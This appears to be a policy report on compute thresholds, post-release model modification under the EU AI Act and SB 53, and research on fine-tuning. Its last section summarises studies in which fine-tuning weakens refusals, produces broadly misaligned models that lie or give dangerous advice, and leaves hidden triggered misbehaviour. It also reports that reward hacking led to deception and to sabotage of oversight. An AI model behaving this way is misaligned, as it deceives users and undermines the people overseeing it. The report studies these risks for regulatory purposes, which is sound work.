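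Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had reasoning training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Epoch AI thinks the scores would barely have moved if OpenAI had used the same amount of compute for more pre-training.

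The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also used more compute when answering, so training doesn't explain the whole difference. The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a better test because it measured one model, R1-Zero, before and after reinforcement learning. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%, and the reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

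A regulator who adds the compute from the two kinds of training therefore can't tell much from the total. If the model in the worked example used 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 8 × 10^23 for reasoning training, it might be far more capable than a model that used all 7.8 × 10^24 for pre-training, but the law would treat both the same.

Epoch AI's second complaint is that the totals leave out relevant work, such as training teacher models and reward models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. The Commission's annex addresses private synthetic data but does not resolve this omission. The third complaint is about changes after training, when a developer or customer gives the model tools or more inference compute.

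### How much training can inference replace?

A developer can use more inference compute by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it write many answers and choosing the best. In case D, this doesn't change the training compute, so the EU's and California's counts stay the same.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, concludes from earlier studies in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that ten times more inference often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training. As a rule of thumb, he treats each tenfold increase in inference as equivalent to about a fivefold increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference would then perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

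Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, for most tasks, 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can substitute for about 100 times more training compute, after which performance levels off. The limit is higher for mathematics and coding, because a program can often check whether an answer is right. For those tasks, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

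The table applies both estimates to the model from the worked example, which took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

| Inference per request | Equivalent training, by Ord's rule | Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | 3.9 × 10^25 | No estimate | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 times | 9.8 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 | Over 7.8 × 10^26 |
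| 1,000,000 times | 1.2 × 10^29 | 7.8 × 10^26 (levels off) | 7.8 × 10^28 |

By either estimate, the model needs only modest amounts of extra inference to perform like one above the thresholds. On Ord's rule, it matches a 10^25 model with about 1.4 times its normal inference and a 10^26 model with 38 times. The bottom row is much less certain. Ord warns that many techniques reach a plateau where more inference no longer helps, though he adds that developers have been pushing the plateaus back quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos note that their figures for compute savings come from experiments not designed to measure them.

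Papers from 2026 have added more examples than new estimates of how much training compute can be replaced by inference compute. *The Inference Gap*, a conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, repeats an earlier finding that small models with extended reasoning can beat models fourteen times larger. *Beyond Training*, a September review by Ansari (2026), relies on the estimates by Pistillo and Villalobos. Qwen3-4B, the small model that matched o3-mini, is a more striking example because it has only about 4 billion parameters. By the standard formula, it would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold, while the largest training set in the Commission's annex has 36 trillion.

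Cost limits how far anyone can substitute inference for training. Extra training is paid for once, but extra inference raises the cost of every answer. Ord calculates that if a model needs 100 times as much inference per task, its developer can run it on only 1% as many tasks with the same chips. A company is therefore unlikely to serve millions of customers this way just to avoid the rules, though an attacker who needs only one software flaw might accept the cost.

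Pistillo and Villalobos would close the gap by adding the extra inference compute to the training total. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally used 10^11 per request and its developer raised that to 10^14, they would treat it as a 10^26 model. Ord argues that such rules have a serious problem. Current thresholds identify dangerous models, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone used the model, so the same weights could exceed it for one customer but not another. He considers a second, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but concedes that it would make the rules more complicated and the boundaries less clear.

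Caparelli Piochi suggests a more modest change, in which the provider would declare the most reasoning it allows on any one request and evaluators would test the model at that maximum. This leaves the threshold unchanged but addresses a related weakness, that tests that use little inference may understate what users can get from the model. It works only while the provider runs the model on its own servers, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can set their own limit.

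### What a filter misses

Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this. They reply that a threshold only has to pick out models for closer study, not predict what those models can do. Epoch AI takes a similar position. It expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute, and notes that regulators can audit compute afterwards and compare it across companies.

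The strength of this reply depends on which models the regulator wants to find. Compute still works fairly well for spotting the newest and strongest models early. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They suggest reviewing the compute threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, perhaps at a tenth of that run's compute. This fits the AI Act's focus on the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the level that counts as most advanced to rise.

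Used this way, the EU threshold now catches too many models. About 20 models seemed to exceed 10^25 at the end of 2024. In April 2026 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more would probably do so within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Erben and colleagues had already recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. Catching too many models wastes companies' and evaluators' time, but it is a fairly safe mistake, and a provider can ask the Commission to exempt a model that poses no systemic risk.

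The reply is much weaker if the aim is to find every model that could do serious harm. As algorithms improve, a given ability takes less compute to reach, so the threshold would have to fall to keep catching these models. Raising it to keep the list short would miss more of them. A filter also has to be right about the models it lets pass, and a low compute figure is now poor evidence that a model is weak.

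DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest known example of a capable model that the EU's compute threshold misses. According to Caparelli Piochi, it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 but took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the threshold. DeepSeek published its weights, so no regulator could have recalled them. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered even fewer models, since Pistillo and Villalobos knew of none above that figure at the end of 2024.

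The European Commission accepts that a model below the training-compute threshold may pose systemic risk, and it can designate such a model. This is a partial remedy, but someone has to notice the model first. That was easy with DeepSeek-R1, because its scores were public. It would be harder with a model whose abilities only showed when a customer gave it a thousand times the usual inference compute. SB 53 gives officials no power to designate such a model.

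None of these studies estimates how often thresholds miss a dangerous model. One well-documented case shows that it can happen, and the exchange rates suggest that many models within a factor of ten or a hundred below the threshold could perform like models above it on some tasks. To estimate how often this happens, someone would have to test a representative sample of models below the threshold, with ample inference compute, for the abilities that worry regulators. The threshold rules don't require developers to run these tests, because the extra duties apply only to models above the threshold.

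## When does a changed model count as a new one?

Compute thresholds determine which models a law covers, but a covered model can change after its provider has tested, documented and released it. Someone then has to decide whether it is still legally the same model. Under the EU's AI Act, the answer depends on who made the change and whether the rule concerns a model or a system. California leaves most of the decision to the developer.

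The AI Act distinguishes between a model and the system someone builds around it. The duties on general-purpose AI models fall on whoever provides the model, while the high-risk rules fall on whoever provides the system. Suppose an insurer puts a chat window and a database of claims around another company's model. This makes the insurer the provider of a system but not of a model, according to *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a journal article on the AI Act by Hacker and Holweg.

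### Changes by the provider

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's "lifecycle" begins with its large pre-training run. Anything the provider later does to the model, even after release, belongs to the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

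Because the changed model still counts as the same model, the provider's duties continue even if the version it documented no longer exists. The provider must keep the technical documentation up to date and continue to apply its copyright policy. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing that risk, and may need to do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions.

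The drawback is that no later change has to count as creating a new model. A provider that retrains a model every night for two years still has the same model, and the guidelines don't specify when it must stop and check. The duty to keep assessing risk partly fills this gap, but only for models with systemic risk. The model in the earlier example, which started at 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, needed almost a year of updates to cross the threshold. Until then, the provider would mostly just have to revise its documents.

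One rule in the guidelines does require comparing a model with its earlier state. If the Commission has exempted a model above the threshold and the facts behind that decision later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission may reverse the decision.

### Changes by someone else

A recital to the AI Act mentions that people may fine-tune a model into a new one, but the act does not specify when doing so makes them the new model's provider. The Commission based its answer on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, which says that a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its original performance, purpose or type. A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for this is that the modification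 used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

It is unclear how strictly the European Commission means this threshold. The guidelines treat the one-third figure as a sign of a significant change, so a smaller modification could still qualify. The Commission's *General FAQ* is more absolute, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on the FAQ could check only its compute use and not consider whether a smaller modification was significant.

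For almost all customers, the arithmetic is not close. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters (7 × 10^10) on ten million tokens (10^7), about as much text as a hundred novels. By the standard formula, this takes:

6 × 7 × 10^10 × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

If the original model took 10^25 FLOP to train, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning used roughly a millionth of this amount. To exceed this threshold, the company would have to train the model on about 8 trillion tokens.

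The number of parameters appears in the formulas for both the original training and the modification, so it cancels out. A modifier who retrains all the weights of a dense model therefore crosses the line only by using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Very few businesses have that much text.

A modifier may not know how much compute the original training took, and may be unable to estimate it. The guidelines then substitute a fixed figure:

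| Original model | Fallback limit for the modification |
|---|---|
| Has systemic risk | One third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Other general-purpose model | One third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The fallback can be much stricter than the normal rule. A company that modifies the 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP model and knows that figure can use up to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP before it crosses the threshold. If it cannot find out or estimate the figure, its limit is 78 times lower. Even so, the fine-tuning in the example would use about one eight-thousandth of the lower limit.

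A modifier whose change meets the criterion mainly has to document the modification and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change. It concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion now and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

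The rule is easy to apply, but it measures how much compute went into a change, not how the change affected the model. Hacker and Holweg object that even minimal fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. The next section tests that claim against the evidence. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), compliance professionals who have had to classify real products, warn in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the threshold may miss changes that need little compute but substantially affect a model's risks.

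One example from Endal and colleagues is a company that sells a platform of chatbots built on GPT-4. It had changed only the prompts and the documents the model could consult, and concluded that it was not a model provider, but decided to keep technical documentation anyway. They also point out that a company that modifies a model already on the market in August 2025 could have duties before the original provider does, because the original provider has until August 2027 to comply.

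### Small changes and divided work

The guidelines also don't say whether a modifier's successive changes add up. The law firm Orrick raises this question in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) and advises companies to keep a running total in case they do. Suppose a company takes another provider's model, which was trained with 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and updates it continually, using 2 × 10^23 FLOP a month. If the updates add up, the company passes the threshold of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in the fourteenth month and becomes a provider, but if each update counts separately, it never does.

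A consultation draft of the guidelines had an extra rule for companies that divide a model's development between them. A modifier would also have become a provider if its compute, added to the original developer's, took the total past 10^25 for the first time. Hacker and Holweg welcomed this as a way to stop companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting up the work.

The Commission left that rule out of the final guidelines. A customer could therefore add 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP to the 7.8 × 10^24 model, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^25. The added compute would be only 29% of the original, so the customer would not become a provider under the one-third criterion. The original provider would not have done the extra training. Unless the Commission designated the model or found the change significant on other grounds, it is unclear who would owe the extra duties.

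For modifications below the one-third threshold, the guidelines do not specify who must ensure that the modified model complies. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. But the AI Act does not require modifiers to tell the provider about their changes. Orrick suggests that providers address this in their contracts, for example by requiring customers to report fine-tuning, allow audits and cover any fines they cause. Such terms are harder to impose on people who download an open-source model, because a provider that adds too many restrictions can lose its open-source exemptions.

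The Commission has said it will review the guidelines as technology and the market change. The July 2025 version was still in use in June 2026, when CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) cited it. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the report's series.

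### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

For high-risk systems, the AI Act has a separate test that does not use compute. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets legal requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

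A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. The provider does not have to repeat tests on parts the change did not affect. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change becomes the provider.

CERRE illustrates the test with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. The case is harder if the retailer only retrains the tool on the past year's applications, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version. Either change could alter how the tool treats some groups of applicants, even if nobody intended that.

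A system can also become high-risk without any technical change, because the test depends on its purpose. Hacker and Holweg say that if a personnel department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE is less certain about milder uses, such as asking a general assistant to summarise CVs that staff then rank themselves. The one-third rule works almost the other way round, since a dangerous change in behaviour can fall outside it if the change took little compute.

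Unlike the one-third rule, the high-risk rules explicitly cover systems that keep learning. Under Article 43(4), a change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. Article 15(4) also requires providers to design these systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to take measures against such feedback loops. A system can therefore learn from use for years without a new assessment, provided it stays within the limits its provider set.

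How much protection this gives depends on the limits. If a provider promised only that overall accuracy would stay above 90%, the system could become much worse for a small group of people and still meet that limit. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. They have a reason to define it broadly, since that means fewer new assessments later.

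Even a well-drawn plan may miss a change's effects on other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a system that estimates the risk of surgery. Its supplier retrains it on data from newer patients, as the approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. Two other systems use its risk scores, one to suggest doses of anaesthetic and the other to decide when to raise an alarm after an operation. Nobody has tested them on the new scores. None of the three systems has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, but together they may have become less safe.

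These questions are largely untested in practice because most of the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. *Article 96*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was still preparing them.

### "Substantially modified" in state law

California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. AGORA's copy of the statute does not define the phrase. Instead, a large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when its models have changed enough to need a new report.

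The developer writes the test and applies it. It must follow its own framework and, within 30 days of making a material change to it, publish the new version with a justification. These duties would expose a company that quietly loosened its definition, but they would not help much if the definition was loose from the start. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports on substantially modified models, but they do not need a framework, so they do not have to explain how they decide which modifications are substantial.

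SB 53 uses a different phrase, "material modifications", in its rule for counting training compute, and does not define that either. An update could perhaps be material enough for its compute to count toward the model's total, but not substantial enough to require a report.

Numbered releases are the easy case because they give a developer an obvious time to publish a report, as Anthropic did with its single system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A company that changes its weights every day has no obvious time to publish unless it chooses one. The statute also refers to versions of a model, so a developer could argue that it owes no new report when it changes only the safety classifiers around the model, even though users might notice the difference.

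The same question will arise in New York and Illinois from January 2027, because their laws use much the same wording. New York's disclosure statements are unlikely to settle it, since they mainly describe the company. Illinois offers a better check because, from 2028, independent auditors could assess whether a developer followed its own definition of a substantial change, although they would still have to start from that definition.

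### Two proposals

Hacker and Holweg want to keep the one-third rule and add a second way for a modifier to become a provider. The modifier would also carry out a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong because of the change. They take the idea from an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. If the scan found a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider however little compute it had used.

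The test would distinguish between changes that fall on the same side of a compute threshold. Fine-tuning a model on a manufacturer's well-curated technical data would not normally count as substantial, but fine-tuning on hate speech would. The test would also distinguish between changes that don't alter the weights. A system that retrieves documents from an ordinary company archive would usually pass the scan, but one that retrieves them from a nuclear regulator's files might not.

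Hacker and Holweg considered a stricter rule, under which every modification would count as substantial until thorough testing showed otherwise. They thought it fitted the AI Act's logic but would burden small companies too heavily, so they proposed a lighter test. Its brief review of the data and the intended use could easily miss the unexpected effects of harmless-looking fine-tuning, which are part of their reason for rejecting a purely compute-based rule. Modifiers would also be judging their own work and would have a reason to find nothing serious.

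For high-risk systems, CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria for a substantial modification, with lists of changes that do and do not qualify, and to exclude routine updates. It recognises that a provider could then change a system a great deal through many updates, none of them substantial by itself. As a possible "backstop", it suggests a periodic check on whether the updates since the last assessment add up to a substantial modification. CERRE does not say how often to check or how to measure the combined change, and it says the Commission should weigh the benefit against the extra work for companies.

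### Cases A and B under each test

The tests give different results for a customer's fine-tuning and a provider's daily updates:

| Test | Case A: fine-tuning by a customer | Case B: daily updates by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| EU model lifecycle | Covers the change only if the provider counts as having made it | Same model throughout, so existing duties continue |
| EU one-third rule | Customer stays far below the line | Does not apply to the provider's own changes |
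| EU substantial modification | Applies only if the system is high-risk | Applies only if the system is high-risk, and exempts changes planned in advance |
| California, SB 53 | Developer decides whether the variant needs a report | Developer decides when the updates need a report |
| Hacker and Holweg's proposal | Customer becomes a provider if the scan finds a major risk | Written for changes by others |
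| CERRE's proposal | Applies only if the system is high-risk | Would add up the updates, but only if the system is high-risk |

The result in case A depends partly on the kind of insurance. Assessing people for life or health insurance is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so a customer who turns a general model into a tool for this purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Car insurance is not on the high-risk list, so a customer who fine-tuned the same model on biased records of past car insurance decisions would not have a high-risk provider's duties. The change would also fall far below the one-third threshold. Hacker and Holweg's test could cover this customer, because they give skewed data used for car insurance as an example of a small change that should count as substantial.

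It is also unclear who modified the model in case A. The Commission says in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor when fine-tuning is done through a provider's interface. In case A the provider holds the weights, but the customer chooses the data. If the provider counts as the modifier, the customer's variant becomes part of the provider's model lifecycle, and a provider with 10,000 such customers might have to keep its documentation and risk assessments current for all their variants. If the customer counts as the modifier, probably nobody has to examine the variant unless it is part of a high-risk system.

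Case B shows most clearly how small changes can go undetected. Suppose the coding assistant refuses 98% of dangerous requests when evaluators test it, and each daily update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. After 200 days it refuses 78%. Reliably detecting the change from one day to the next would require trying more than 150,000 requests on each version. About a hundred requests on each would be enough to see the decline if the latest version were compared with the one evaluators tested.

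A rule that measures change from the tested version can therefore catch this kind of drift much more easily. The test for high-risk systems partly does this, because it refers back to the initial conformity assessment, but it still depends on whether a particular change affected compliance. A Californian developer could write a cumulative test into its framework, though SB 53 does not require one. CERRE's periodic check is the only proposal here that expressly adds the updates together. It would not cover the assistant in case B, because helping programmers write code is not in itself a high-risk use.

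## What can fine-tuning change after a model has been tested?

Fine-tuning by a customer, as in case A, usually takes far less compute than the EU's one-third threshold. A threshold that high makes sense only if small changes rarely matter, and experiments since 2023 show that they can. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples has made models refuse less often, or behave badly on subjects the examples didn't cover. There is much less evidence on whether fine-tuning gives models dangerous new abilities.

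### How a fine-tuning service works

Suppose a software company wants a model that answers insurers' questions in a fixed format. With OpenAI's service, it chooses a starting model and uploads a file of at least ten prompts, each with the answer it wants. OpenAI trains the model on its own machines, where the weights stay, and gives the resulting variant a new identifier. The company can then use the variant like any other model. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for programmers, the starting model can itself be a variant from an earlier job, so customers can build on earlier changes.

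Training adjusts the weights to make the customer's answers more probable. If θ stands for the tested weights and Δθ for the change, the service looks for the Δθ that minimises this sum, as set out by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*:

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

In each example *i*, *s* is a standing instruction, *u* is the user's message and *a* is the answer the customer wants. The sum falls as those answers become more likely. It has no term for anything else the model does, so nothing in the calculation preserves the refusals that evaluators measured at θ.

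In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader, which the service uses to score the model's answers during training, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains. The grader can be an exact-match check, a short program or another model with marking instructions.

A customer who downloads an open-weight model can train it on their own machines without such a service. The developer doesn't see the training data or the resulting model and cannot withdraw either. Some companies also sell training services for other developers' open models. With Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, for example, the customer writes the training program, and Tinker runs it and stores the results. Thinking Machines Lab could therefore inspect much of the training, but the model's original developer still sees none of it.

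### Services on offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026 and will stop accepting training jobs from everyone else on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned variants will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI gave no reason in the notice, so the closure is not evidence that it found the service unsafe.

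Microsoft also hosts fine-tuning of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 it extended support for fine-tuning GPT-4o for existing customers. By then, hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, according to the Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists GPT-5 as available by invitation only.

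Google Cloud made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, along with "continuous tuning" (further training of an already tuned model), according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. In September, it had added a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning with reward rules that customers write. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a generation behind the Gemini 4 models that Google released the same month.

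Fine-tuning services for open models have fewer restrictions. Thinking Machines Lab announced in *Tinker*, a December 2025 post, that it had dropped its waiting list and anyone could sign up. The service began with 14 models and has since added more than 20, ranging from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, according to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). In *Together Post-Training*, Together AI advertises a similar service for models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and tells customers that they will own the result.

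An AI model can now also do much of the customer's fine-tuning work. In a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab, the company's model Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. Inkling wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its own errors. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi) reported in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) that the job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. The smaller model's prediction error on new data fell by about 15%. Rules written with the expectation that a skilled engineer will supervise each modification may not suit customers who fine-tune models this way.

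### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues tested what happens when an honest customer trains a model on ordinary data. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat with a single pass through well-known collections of everyday requests and helpful answers. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 requests that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

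| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget some of its safety training as it learns the new material, or training it only to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse. Refusals weakened more consistently for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other requests, so an average score could hide a large change in one area.

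These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much a current model would change. But the results show that a provider cannot assume a safety report on the original weights still holds for a customer's fine-tuned version, even if the customer meant no harm and uploaded nothing objectionable.

### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But according to a summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

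*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. The insecure code was nearly identical with or without that request, so the model seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code.

Even if each exchange ran to 1,000 tokens, 6,000 of them would come to only six million, which is nowhere near the one-third line.

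Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it from code to advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it misbehave broadly, while training it on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, one model suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and a person checking the data would be more likely to miss them.

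Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. This matters for services that let customers write the grader that scores a model's answers. Few customers would reward wrong answers on purpose, but many could write a grader that a model learns to satisfy without doing the task. Microsoft warns its users to look for this problem, called reward hacking. When the researchers trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it did not become broadly misaligned, but it deceived people more and was more likely to sabotage oversight.

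Most of these experiments used synthetic data that researchers had deliberately filled with errors. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data, misbehaviour appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but only once three-quarters of the code was insecure. Human-written data seems less hazardous. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found no reliable effect from fine-tuning models on web pages about villains and domination, but question-and-answer pairs they generated from the same pages did cause broad misbehaviour. A company that trains a model on its staff's own writing may therefore face less risk than one that has a model turn its records into questions and answers. None of these experiments used biased insurance decisions like those in case A.

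### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including unpleasant ones. Training a model on bad answers strengthens its internal representation of a character who would give them, and that kind of character behaves badly in other ways too.

Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing activity inside GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They found a pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", that was most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Adding this pattern to the original model made it misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar pattern shared across four unrelated subjects. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7%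 to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead explains the effect as an erosion of safety training. That would fit what Qi and colleagues found, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw about as much misbehaviour after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026) explores whether training a model to contradict its own beliefs could be another cause.

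If the persona explanation is right, the tested model already contains the tendencies that fine-tuning brings out. In that case, the amount of compute a customer uses is a poor indicator of how far the model's behaviour could change.

### Does fine-tuning add dangerous abilities?

Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing requests without making it more capable. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, on the work by Qi and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuning had removed guardrails and exposed behaviour that was already there. This is somewhat reassuring if evaluators have also tested the model without its refusal training, as some outside testers did with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, because their results already cover what a version that refuses less could do.

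Fine-tuning can add useful abilities. Thinking Machines Lab reports that ordinary fine-tuning raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 42.9% to 63.2% on a test of using software tools. The model reached 70.6% with a newer method in which it also learns from its own answers. The law firm DLA Piper says it has seen institutions quickly and materially change what open models can do with fairly small datasets and far less than a third of the original compute, though it gives no figures.

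Fine-tuning can improve a model on the intended tasks while making it worse at others. This happened when the information company Thomson Reuters tried simple fine-tuning on its models, according to Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*.

Evidence that fine-tuning improves tool use does not show that it could teach a model to design a pathogen. The experiments on refusals and misalignment do not settle this either, because they measured how models behaved, not how much more they could do. OpenAI tells customers that reinforcement fine-tuning cannot help a model that never succeeds at a task, so that method may be better at strengthening a weak ability than at creating a new one.

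### What providers do about it

Providers start by screening the data. Microsoft checks customers' uploads for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and rejects the fine-tuning job if it finds too much, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. OpenAI also screens training files automatically.

This kind of screening worked badly in 2023. Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. The screening built into the fine-tuning service flagged none of them. GPT-4 gave all 100 the worst possible score, so OpenAI could have built a better filter even then. But no content filter would solve the problem with Alpaca and Dolly, because those datasets are meant to be harmless.

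A provider can also add examples of refusals to whatever the customer uploads. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of them to Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst score fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. That was still more than three times the rate before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 worked no better.

The provider then tests the finished variant. OpenAI assesses each one in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the variant and blocks it if harmful answers are too frequent. These tests directly address the problem that Qi and colleagues found, because they evaluate the new weights instead of relying on a report about the old ones.

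The tests are less useful for harms that are not on the list. A tool could quote higher premiums to one ethnic group without writing anything offensive and still pass OpenAI's tests in all 13 categories. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations for their particular use.

A variant may also behave well in a general test and badly in the setting it was trained for. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they reworded a remark about being bored on a road trip so that it mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

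Repairs can be misleading for the same reason. Wang and colleagues found that training a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1% on their test. Dubiński and colleagues tried a similar repair with up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Their models could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original coding data. The experiments were small and artificial, but they suggest that evaluators should test a variant with prompts like those in the customer's data.

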